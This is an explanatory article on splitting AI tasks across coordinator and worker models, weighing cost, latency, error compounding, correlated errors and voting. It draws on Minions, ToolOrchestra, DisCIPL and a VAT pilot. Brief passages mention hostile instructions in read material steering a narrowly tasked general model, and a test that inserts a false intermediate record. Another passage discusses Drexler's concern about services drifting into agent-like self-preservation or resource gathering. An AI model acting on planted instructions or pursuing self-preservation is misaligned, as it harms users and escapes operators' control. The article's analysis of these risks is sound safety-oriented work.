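# Splitting AI tasks across several smaller models: safety, cost and latency

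## What it means to split an AI task across several models

Some AI systems divide a task into parts, give each part to a separate model call, and combine the results. This is called task decomposition, and each part is called a subtask. *Task Decomposition*, a chapter in CeSIA's AI safety textbook, gives the example of summarising a book. The system summarises each chapter separately, then uses those summaries to build a summary of the whole book.

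Firms that run AI products at scale are interested in splitting tasks across models because they want to pay for the strongest model only where they need it. Safety researchers are interested because they want systems whose parts they can test, restrict and inspect. Both groups usually expect to give most parts of a task to models smaller than the best available one. Whether one design can serve both aims depends on practical details, starting with how models run and how providers charge for them.

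### How a language model runs and what it costs

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and returns text. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a guide for developers, describes writing a prompt as the way to "program" a model, usually with instructions or a few worked examples. A call is one prompt and the output it produces. Models process text in tokens, which are short, common runs of characters. Older OpenAI documentation hosted by Microsoft gives the rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters or three quarters of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research paper at about 125,000.

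A model's context is all the text it can use when it produces its next output: instructions, documents, earlier messages, and whatever it has already written of the answer. A model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so if a second call depends on the result of a first, the surrounding software has to copy that result into the second call's context. This passing of instructions or results is called a handoff, and every handoff adds tokens. The upper limit on context is now large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model OpenAI sells. Long contracts and reports fit easily, so document length alone seldom forces anyone to split a task.

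Providers charge by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. The table lists standard rates from autumn 2026 for short prompts, in US dollars per million tokens, for the most and least expensive current general models from each of two providers.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
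| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Within one provider's range, the top model costs 80 or 100 times as much per token as the bottom one. Output costs five times as much as input for every model. In Anthropic's worked bill for an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5, 50,000 tokens of input cost $0.20 and 15,000 tokens of output cost $0.30. The middle column of the table shows the rate with prompt caching. When several calls begin with the same text, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for that portion. In the same coding session, caching 40,000 of the input tokens cuts the input charge from $0.20 to just under $0.05. Haiku 5.5's low rates rise fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

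### What counts as small, and what counts as trusted

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The two price lists don't give parameter counts, so for commercial models "small" in practice means cheap. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) instead defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be practical. According to the paper, most models under about 10 billion parameters met this definition in 2025, but the definition doesn't include that number because hardware improves and a fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

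"Trusted" is a looser word, and operators who use it may have quite different things in mind:

- **Testing.** Someone has tried the model on many cases like the ones it will meet.
- **Narrow scope.** A model whose only job is to return the termination date in a clause leaves few kinds of output to check.
- **Control.** A company that runs a model on its own machine keeps its documents in the building, and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model overnight.
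- **Weakness.** A model that cannot plan a long intrusion or write working malware is a poor vehicle for serious harm, even if its training has gone wrong somewhere.

A model can meet one of these reasons for trust without meeting the others. A small model that an employee downloaded last week may be weak and under local control but untested for the job. A frontier model may have been tested for months and still be able to do great damage. Narrowness is especially ambiguous because it can describe either the job or the model. A general model given a narrow job keeps its other abilities, and a hostile instruction in the material it reads may make it use them.

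### Three ways to arrange the calls

In a chain, each call uses the output of an earlier one and has to wait for it. Amazon Science's *How task decomposition and smaller LLMs can make AI more affordable* describes a chain that builds a website for an individual visitor. A "personalizer" model reads the visitor's profile and the company's design guidelines, then writes a description of the site and a list of visual elements. An image model draws the elements. A third model turns the description into code, and a quality check can follow. Judging by the prompts, the image and coding models both need the personalizer's output but not each other's, so the chain branches after the first step.

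Parallel workers process different pieces of the material at the same time, and a final step combines their outputs. For example, each worker can summarize a different chapter. This method works well when the material divides easily into pieces and a worker can answer each question from one piece alone.

A coordinator-and-workers arrangement adds a component, the coordinator, that reads the request, decides on the subtasks, assigns them to workers and combines the results. Many papers call the coordinator an "orchestrator" and the workers "subagents". The coordinator may be a language model that uses smaller models as tools, or it may be ordinary program code; Belcak and colleagues describe both. A model can divide each request differently and assign further subtasks after reading the first results. Code follows a division that its programmers fixed in advance, so it is less adaptable but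 easier to test. Working systems often mix the arrangements, for instance by having a coordinator run its workers in parallel.

Two other techniques resemble decomposition but are different. A router examines each query and sends all of it to one model, cheap or expensive, so the task is never split. Mixture-of-experts is a design for a single model in which certain layers contain many sub-networks and a learned switch activates a few of them for each token. These "experts" pass numbers to each other within a single call. An operator cannot give one of them its own instructions, read its handoffs or replace it with a better-tested part, and the safety arguments for splitting mostly rely on an operator being able to do these things.

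Splitting a task and using small models are also separate decisions. A company can divide its work among twelve calls to the same frontier model, or hand a whole task to one small model. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had subquestions answered in separate contexts to keep biasing details of the original question away from each answer. Any such benefit comes from the separation and would not require a smaller model. When a split system does well or badly, it therefore helps to check which of the two changes was responsible.

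### Where the idea came from

The safety arguments came first. In 2018 the research non-profit Ought presented a project on factored cognition, the idea that many small, mostly independent tasks can add up to sophisticated reasoning. *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the person gets the answer immediately. With their help, she can answer more than she could alone. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the second level has 10,000 helpers, none of whom needs to know the original question.

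The purpose was to record people working through problems in small explicit steps, so that developers could train a model to imitate those steps and then apply it repeatedly. This is a central component of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, researcher Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In a later tutorial, Ought contrasted supervising a system's individual reasoning steps with training and judging it only on final results. Ought left open which tasks would remain impossible however many helpers were available.

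Drexler (2019) proposed a related design for a different reason in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler suggested that very capable AI could consist of many services, built to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", which together would cover the tasks people want done. Earlier studies of advanced AI had typically assumed a single agent with goals of its own. For a service whose job ends, self-preservation and gathering resources would only interfere with the job. A stable product with a specific purpose is also well suited to extensive testing before release.

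Drexler wanted to limit each service's task but not its knowledge. A translation service turns one text into another and stops, but it would translate better with a deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering. He also devoted a chapter to the risks of his own model, including the risk that AI services could help people build dangerous agents. Limiting each service does not guarantee that the whole system stays limited, and he left for further study how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like an agent. His point about testing applies only in part to current systems, because he had in mind products of a dedicated development process, whereas a worker today may be a general model with a page of instructions.

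The commercial case rests on prices. According to Amazon Science, moving to the next smaller size of model often saves 70% to 90% of the cost, and small models that developers have specialised for a job such as summarising or answering questions can match an unmodified frontier model on it. Dividing a complex task into jobs of that kind should then capture the saving without much loss of quality. The article is candid about what could go wrong. It includes a rough formula for the total work when *k* models share a task of size *n*:

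total work ≈ *n* + *k*^*m*, with *m* greater than 1 and at most 2

The formula's first term is the work of processing the whole task. The second is the work of coordinating *k* workers, which reaches *k*² when every worker's result has to agree with every other's. Doubling the number of workers from 12 to 24 then quadruples the coordination. The formula has no measured constants and ignores price differences between models, so it shows little more than the direction of change. Amazon Science also warns that a split system may miss connections that only show up in the full context, and suggests that small applications are often better off with one large model.

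Belcak and colleagues, a group with ties to the chip maker NVIDIA, go much further. They write about agents, software that lets a language model use tools and take several steps towards a goal. They argue that small models are powerful enough for the language work inside agents, better suited to it, and cheaper for the vast majority of calls. In their view, an agent typically uses a small part of a model's abilities, because it repeats the same few operations in a strict format that other code can parse. Developers can train a small model for such an operation in a few GPU-hours. Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one of 70 to 175 billion. For jobs that need general reasoning, the group favours mixed systems that use small models by default and large ones sparingly.

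The most common objection to using small models is that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, however narrow the task. Belcak and colleagues reply, in part, that agents already break problems into subtasks so simple that the extra understanding adds little. That reply assumes that someone or something has divided the problem well. A second objection is that specialised models lose economies of scale. A provider can keep one general model busy around the clock, while a specialised one may sit idle, and a firm that hosts its own models must also pay for the machines and staff. Belcak and colleagues concede that this question is unsettled. Another difficulty is that, since their paper appeared, OpenAI has begun winding down the fine-tuning platform that customers used to specialise its models, and no longer admits new users.

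*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in the workflow tool Open Operator, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through screenshots. These estimates come from judging the kinds of call each agent makes, not from swapping the models and measuring the results. The percentages also count calls, not costs, and the calls that remain with the large model (architectural reasoning, debugging, recovery from unexpected errors) may well be the long and expensive ones.

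### The claims to test

Proponents of splitting claim two benefits and concede one drawback, each relative to a single-model baseline, in which one strong model does the same task alone.

Advocates of splitting a task across several models claim that it is cheaper and safer, but concede that it makes the user wait longer. The cost comparison is meaningful only if it holds quality constant and includes the cost of failed attempts. The safety claim combines several ideas: each model has access to less and can do less, smaller or better-tested models deserve more trust, and people can inspect the steps in between. Any of these could be true while the others are false. The wait grows because of the added steps, although running workers in parallel can shorten it.

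### An invented example: checking a contract

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company receives a contract of 60,000 tokens, roughly 45,000 words, and wants a memo on every clause that conflicts with company policy.

In the single-model version, a frontier model reads the whole contract, writes 1,500 tokens of notes and then a memo of 1,500 tokens. (The count leaves out the policy rules and instructions, which would add about 1,000 tokens.)

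In the split version, a frontier model acts as coordinator. It reads the contract's table of contents and the policy rules (2,000 tokens in total) and writes a 300-token plan that assigns sections to workers. A simple program divides the contract according to the plan. The workers are twelve small models running in parallel. Each reads 6,000 tokens, about 5,000 of them contract text and the rest rules and instructions, and writes 400 tokens of findings. In a final call, a frontier model reads the 4,800 tokens of findings with 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes the memo.

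| Step | Model | Calls | Tokens read per call | Tokens written per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model version | frontier | 1 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Split version: plan | frontier | 1 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Split version: check sections | small | 12 | 6,000 | 400 |
| Split version: write memo | frontier | 1 | 5,800 | 1,500 |

The split version's models read 79,800 tokens instead of 60,000 and write 6,600 instead of 3,000, but the frontier model's share falls to 7,800 tokens read and 1,800 written. The waiting time depends on the plan, the slowest of the twelve workers, and the memo, which run in sequence. No model reads the whole contract. If clause 3 defines a term that clause 41 depends on, the two clauses may still go to different workers, and the call that writes the memo receives only the workers' findings.

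## Dividing the work and handing it over

In the contract example, the problem with clauses 3 and 41 starts in the coordinator's plan, which does not record that one depends on the other. Following a task from the first plan to the combined result helps show where such faults enter.

### From request to result

The coordinator receives the request and whatever part of the material it is allowed to see. It lists the subtasks and notes which ones need the results of others. Engineers draw this as a dependency graph, in which each subtask is a point and an arrow runs from it to every subtask that needs its output. The arrows must not form a loop, because each subtask in the loop would need another's output first and none could start.

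Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, gives a compact example from value-added tax on cross-border sales. The system has to classify the goods or services, determine which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the supplier charges the tax or the customer accounts for it (the "reverse charge"). The graph has five subtasks in four layers:

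classification → jurisdiction → rate lookup and exemption check → reverse charge

The rate lookup and the exemption check both need the first two results but not each other's, so they can run at the same time.

Santos fixed this graph in advance. A model that draws a new graph for each request can leave out an arrow, as with clauses 3 and 41. It can also divide the subtasks badly. If one worker checks the contract's payment terms and another its termination terms, a clause on refunds after termination belongs to both, and they may disagree about it. If neither brief covers that clause, no worker checks it. A gap like this is worse than an overlap because it doesn't show up in the workers' reports.

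Next the coordinator writes a brief for each subtask, containing the input, the instructions and the required answer format. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the coordinator instructs a small model to extract a company's total revenue for 2015 from one passage of a financial report, to look for the income statement, and to abstain if the figure is missing. The worker returns an answer with an explanation and a citation. Permission to abstain matters because most passages will not contain the figure.

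A brief usually fails because it leaves something out. Santos's first specification omitted the invoice's line items from the reverse-charge worker's input, although that worker needs them to calculate the tax. It received the amounts only if an earlier worker happened to repeat them. With two workers, cases that required an amount failed every time until Santos corrected the specification and reran the main experiment.

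The coordinator then chooses a worker for each brief from a catalogue of the available models, their prices and their abilities. To build the catalogue for *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran each model on ten sample tasks and had another model describe its strengths and weaknesses. Coordinators choose badly even with a catalogue. Su and colleagues gave two untrained coordinators 300 hard questions and asked them to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, chose itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases.

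As reports come in, the coordinator has to track which subtasks are finished and which are still waiting. In Santos's system, ordinary program code does this with two ledgers, one listing open subtasks and their dependencies, and the other holding completed records, the results of checks, and a count of retries. The system retries a subtask, up to a fixed limit, if its report arrives late, lacks a field or contradicts the rule it cites, but a wrong answer in the right form can still pass these checks.

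The last step uses the workers' reports to produce either the finished result or a new round of subtasks. Contradictions between reports can surface at this step. For example, one worker may report that the contract caps the supplier's liability, while another finds an indemnity without a cap. A model that sees only the two findings can't determine whether the second clause overrides the first. It needs either the citations and access to the text, or the ability to create another subtask that reads both clauses together.

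### Who should divide the work

Many designs put the strongest model in charge and give the routine work to small ones. DisCIPL, a system from MIT's computer science laboratory CSAIL, is an extreme version. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the coordinator and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as the worker. The coordinator reads the request and writes a short Python program, but writes none of the answer itself.

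One test request is for a sentence of exactly 18 words whose fourth word is "Glasgow", eighth is "in" and eleventh is "and". The program starts many copies of the sentence in parallel, up to 32 in the sentence tests. At each step the small model extends every copy, and the program inserts a required word where one is due. It then scores each copy by the probability the small model assigns to the inserted word at that point. A copy that begins "The students at Glasgow" scores much higher than one that begins "The big brown Glasgow". The program drops low-scoring copies, duplicates high-scoring ones and continues. If the program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again.

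The copies compete to write the same sentence rather than each writing a part of it, though MIT CSAIL describes the method as dividing the legwork among small models. The work is divided between planning and execution, and between one step of the sentence and the next.

The table shows the share of outputs that met every constraint. The sentence and paragraph tasks come from an existing benchmark, and the puzzles include poems with a fixed word count, shopping lists within a budget, and travel itineraries.

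| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| DisCIPL (GPT-4o plans, Llama-3.2-1B writes) | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2024 | 95% | 99% | 82% |

GPT-4o could describe how to build a sentence that it could not reliably write itself. But meeting the constraints made the sentences less fluent. A model acting as judge gave DisCIPL's sentences 5.7 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 9.1 for GPT-4o's and 7.7 for o1's. Results also depended on the quality of the plan. When the researchers showed GPT-4o a human-written program for the same type of task, success on sentences rose from 81% to 94%. On one type of paragraph task, errors left 32% of attempts without a result, and the human-written example reduced this to 2%.

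MIT CSAIL's *New method enables small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* reports that DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than o1's and its cost was 80.2% lower, but gives no running times. The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because a few lines of code can count words or add up prices but can't decide whether a contract clause conflicts with company policy.

ToolOrchestra reverses the arrangement. Su and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Orchestrator-8B, to coordinate workers that include GPT-5, smaller general models, specialised mathematics and coding models, web search and a code interpreter. In each turn, the coordinator reasons about the state of the task, calls one tool or model, reads the response and decides what to do next. It can take at most 50 turns.

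The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. For each attempt the researchers recorded a list *M*: how often the coordinator used each tool, whether the answer was correct, and the money and time spent, both counted as negatives. They rescaled each entry against the other attempts in the batch. A second list, *P*, holds weights between 0 and 1 for what a given user cares about. The reward is then:

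*R* = *M* · *P* if the attempt solved the task, and 0 if it did not

The dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products. A cheap wrong answer therefore earns nothing. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices during training to keep the coordinator from learning one fixed routine.

They tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields), FRAMES (questions that draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (customer service conversations that require tools). The cost and time in the table are averages over the first two benchmarks.

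| Coordinator and workers | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (US cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search, code and other basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, directing other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B directing other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

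The first row is the single-model baseline. The trained coordinator scored slightly higher for about 30% of the cost and 41% of the time. On τ²-Bench, it cost 10.3 cents and took 8.6 minutes, compared with 31.3 cents and 20.2 minutes for GPT-5 with basic tools.

Prompting a strong model to coordinate is not enough to make it a good coordinator. GPT-5 did much worse as a coordinator than it did working alone. Su and colleagues attribute this to its habit of delegating to GPT-5-mini, which it called an average of 5.6 times per task, compared with 2.7 calls to GPT-5 itself. The untrained Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 about six times per task and got better answers at a higher price.

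The comparison with GPT-5 calls for caution. OpenAI had reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7, and their system's 80.2 falls between the two. The small coordinator also depends heavily on its workers. When the researchers swapped the models it had trained with for unfamiliar ones that did not include GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam and 48.8 on τ²-Bench, while the cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still beat the other coordinators given the same replacements.

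An earlier result helps explain why a small coordinator can work. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024) separated breaking a question into subquestions from answering them, then tried to teach each skill to a smaller model by training it on a larger model's outputs (distillation). The smaller model learned to divide questions successfully, but teaching it to solve them led to a considerable loss of performance, and the solving skill did not carry over well to other kinds of question. This is plausibly because solving requires a lot of stored knowledge, which a small model has less room for, while dividing follows patterns that recur across subjects.

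DisCIPL and ToolOrchestra used different models on different tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which arrangement is better, but their results do suggest when to use each. A strong coordinator with small workers makes sense when planning is the hard part and each step is easy to do or to check. When some steps need frontier-level knowledge, a small coordinator can save money by sending only those steps to a frontier model, but it has to be trained to pick them out.

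### Why short subtasks beat a free conversation

*Minions* tests a setup in which only a small model on the user's own machine can read a long document, and a frontier model in the cloud has to answer a question about it. Sending the whole document to the cloud gives accurate answers but is expensive. Narayan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the cloud model and tested it with questions about financial reports, patient records and scientific papers.

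The first design let the two models exchange messages freely until the cloud model gave an answer. The local model had the document, and the cloud model had only the question. This design cut the cloud bill about thirtyfold, but average accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.0%.

In the conversations, the cloud model often sent complicated instructions that applied to the whole document. To find out why this hurt performance, the researchers ran small experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Splitting instructions with several parts into separate requests raised performance by 56 points. Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered performance on a simple extraction task by 13%.

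The second design avoids both problems with a three-step loop:

1. The cloud model writes code that cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a single-step instruction. It doesn't need to read the document to do this, and a function of under fifteen lines can generate hundreds of subtasks.
2. The local machine runs the code and the local model works through the subtasks in parallel. The software discards every response in which the model abstained.
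3. The cloud model reads the remaining responses. It either answers the question or writes new code for another round, which might look more closely at a promising chunk.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole document | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, alone | 44.4% | $0 |
| The two models in free conversation | 63.0% | $0.008 |
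| The two models with short subtasks | 70.9% | $0.042 |

The short subtasks recovered 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at a cost 5.7 times lower according to the abstract, or about 5.5 times lower based on the average costs in the table. The local model alone scored 44.4%. Free conversation closed about two thirds of the gap between that score and GPT-4o's, while short subtasks closed about 95%.

However, all of the improvement came from the patient records (63.5% to 74.0%) and scientific papers (45.0% to 58.2%). On financial reports, both designs scored 80.4%, but the one with short subtasks cost over seven times as much. A simpler alternative to splitting is retrieval, in which software searches the document for relevant passages and sends only those to the cloud model. On the financial reports, retrieval with OpenAI's search tools achieved a similar balance of cost and accuracy. It did worse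 at summarising novels, because the necessary information is spread through the whole book.

Narayan and colleagues count the local model as free, leaving out the cost of hardware and electricity. They calculated waiting time rather than measuring it, and found that under some important conditions it would be at most five times as long as with the cloud model alone. Accuracy also depends on the size of the local model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the system reached only about half of GPT-4o's accuracy.

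### How finely to divide

In *Minions*, making subtasks shorter improved accuracy up to a point. Raising the number of distinct instructions per round from 1 to 16 improved accuracy by up to 14 points and doubled the amount of text the cloud model had to read. Beyond 16, accuracy fell. Cutting the document into chunks of 5 pages instead of 100 added 11.7 points and multiplied the amount of text the cloud model had to read by 2.4.

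Those experiments changed the amount of work as well as its division. Santos's pilot changed only the number of workers, keeping the same model, tools, checks and five tax subtasks in the same order. With two workers, one did classification and jurisdiction and the other did the rest. With three, classification and jurisdiction went to separate workers, and with five, each subtask had its own worker. For comparison, Santos also ran a single agent without a coordinator, which produced the whole determination and could redo it after a failed check.

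| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 |
| Coordinator, one worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 |
| Coordinator, two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 |
| Coordinator, three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 |
| Coordinator, five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 |

The middle arrangements did best, and the pattern of errors suggests why. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong results first went wrong at the jurisdiction step, where the worker was also given all the other rules. With two workers, no error began there. With five, the finer division had moved most errors to the last step, where a worker with limited information had to reconcile records that others had written, and 39 of 46 errors began there.

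This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Santos tested 40 invented cases, five times each. Two workers beat five by 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 12.5 points, so the result missed the standard Santos had set before the experiment. Their 11-point lead over one worker was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons either. Extra tokens might also explain the two-worker system's lead. When Santos gave the single agent a longer prompt, its use rose to 13,230 tokens and its accuracy to only 76.5%, but the remaining gap to the two-worker system could also be due to chance.

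A further test suggests that dividing a task makes the result more vulnerable to errors in intermediate records. Santos replaced one such record with a false one in the correct format. Accuracy fell to 34.5% with two or three workers and to 31.0% with five, compared with 56.0% for the single agent. Part of that difference comes from how the test was run, because the single agent had already written its other answers when the false record was inserted.

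The pilot has other limits. The same rule engine generated the cases and the correct answers. Every worker ran on the same low-cost model, so the results don't show what happens when a strong coordinator directs weaker workers. Santos estimates that a study able to confirm effects of this size would need about 90 cases. Until such a study is done, the pilot supports only a rule of thumb for tasks of this kind, which is to put one boundary between preparing the facts and drawing the conclusion, and to be slow to add more.

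### What separate workers do not share

In 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, objected to splitting work among several agents at all. By Santos's summary, it argued that such systems are fragile because they scatter context and implicit decisions among the agents.

The second part of the argument is harder to answer. Suppose one worker on the contract reads "affiliate" as including the parent company and another reads it as subsidiaries only. Neither mentions the choice, because neither was asked about it. Each report makes sense on its own, but the memo that combines them is wrong. A better brief would have helped only if the coordinator had foreseen the question. The danger is greatest when the workers' choices must fit together, as when several write parts of one program, and smaller when each looks up a separate fact.

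By contrast, Santos cites Anthropic's report that a coordinator with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal research benchmark, using roughly 15 times the tokens. This shows that a system can do well even when some context is lost, but not that dividing the work caused the gain, since a single agent with a far larger token budget might also have improved. A 2026 paper on a system called OneFlow, which Santos also discusses, supports using a single agent when all the agents would run on the same model, because one strong agent can often match them at lower cost. That argument is weaker when the workers are much cheaper models.

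In *Minions*, a small model did worse as its text grew longer, so giving every worker the full record as a remedy could make small workers less accurate. Santos's single worker, which saw everything, was not the most accurate either. As a compromise, ToolOrchestra's coordinator keeps the history of the whole task, including each response, while a worker sees only what its call contains.

A cheaper compromise for the contract is to copy the definitions section into every brief. If the section is 2,000 tokens long, the twelve workers read a total of 96,000 tokens instead of 72,000. The worker with clause 41 then has the definition it needs, if the drafters put it in the definitions section and not in clause 3.

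## How errors build up and how checks contain them

Copying the definitions into every brief gives the twelve workers most of what they need, but each can still misread its section of the contract. The memo is reliable only if all twelve sets of findings are right.

### From one worker to twelve

Let *p* be the probability that a worker gets its subtask right. If errors are independent, so that one worker's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply. Two workers are both right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* workers with probability:

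P(all right) = *p*^*n*

Suppose each contract worker is right 98% of the time. The chance that all twelve are right is then 0.98^12 ≈ 0.78, so more than one memo in five rests on at least one wrong finding. To get all twelve right 95% of the time, each worker would have to be right 99.6% of the time.

Independent errors are close to the worst case here. If no two errors ever fell in the same contract, all twelve findings would be right 76% of the time (1 − 12 × 0.02). If every worker made errors on the same difficult contracts, the figure would be 98%. The formula also leaves out errors in the plan and the final memo.

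Errors can also build up within a single model's reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured errors within single reasoning traces on tasks where the model had to keep track of a changing state. A step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. Splitting the work into separate calls can stop a mistake from spreading, but only if the handoff doesn't pass it on. In Santos's tax pilot, false records were passed on this way.

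### Retries and votes

One remedy is to check each result and rerun the subtask once if the check rejects it. Suppose the check catches 90% of errors. A final result is then right if the first attempt was right, or if it was wrong, the check caught it and the retry succeeded:

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.9976

Another remedy is to give each subtask to three workers and take the majority answer. The result is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

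0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 ≈ 0.9988

| Arrangement | One subtask right | All twelve right | Worker calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker per subtask | 98% | 78% | 12 |
| Check and one retry | 99.76% | 97% | about 12.2, plus 12 checks |
| Majority of three | 99.88% | 98.6% | 36 |

The retry achieves nearly as much as the vote for far fewer worker calls, provided that the check itself is cheap.

Both calculations depend on assumptions that often fail in real systems. The retry calculation assumes no false alarms. If the check also rejects 10% of correct results, retries replace some correct answers with wrong ones, and the chance of a fully correct set falls from 97% to 95%. The number of retries per contract rises from about 0.2 to 1.4. Both remedies also need an answer that software can check or compare. Three workers who each write a paragraph about an indemnity clause will use different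 words, so the system needs a way to decide whether two of them agree.

It matters most that errors are independent. Suppose half of a worker's errors come from passages that the model misreads every time. Rerunning the subtask produces the same misreading, and all three copies in a majority vote give the same wrong answer. Majority voting then gets all twelve subtasks right 88% of the time, and retrying does so 87% of the time. If all the errors were of this kind, neither remedy would improve on 78%.

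### Why workers make the same mistakes

Copies of a model share the same training and are usually given the same brief. If the brief omits something, as Santos's first specification omitted the invoice's line items, every copy lacks it, and voting among them cannot correct the omission, however many copies vote.

Using different models reduces the problem less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and designs, so choosing better models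 may make their errors less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasting and suggests that it comes from training on much of the same internet text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and a common underlying architecture.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth is:

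effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/*φ*, or about 2.6 votes.

Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators, who disagreed with each other on many of the sentences.

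Results on legal questions with fixed answers are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a vote among three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of combinations.

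Some results are more favourable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in committees of different models were independent enough for voting to work in practice. Findings differ partly because voting is compared with different baselines. A vote can be more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best one, because weaker models lower its accuracy. For a company that already knows which of its models is best, the useful comparison is between three votes from cheap models and one call to the best model.

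### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for splitting and voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the IT services company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system had to get every one right. Working alone, leading models of the time were reliable up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

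The system, MAKER, had each worker make a single move. The worker received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy. If the previous move had not involved the smallest disk, the worker was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The worker returned its move and the resulting position, which became the next worker's input.

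Several workers attempted each move, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes. If a worker is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes go to one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability:

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

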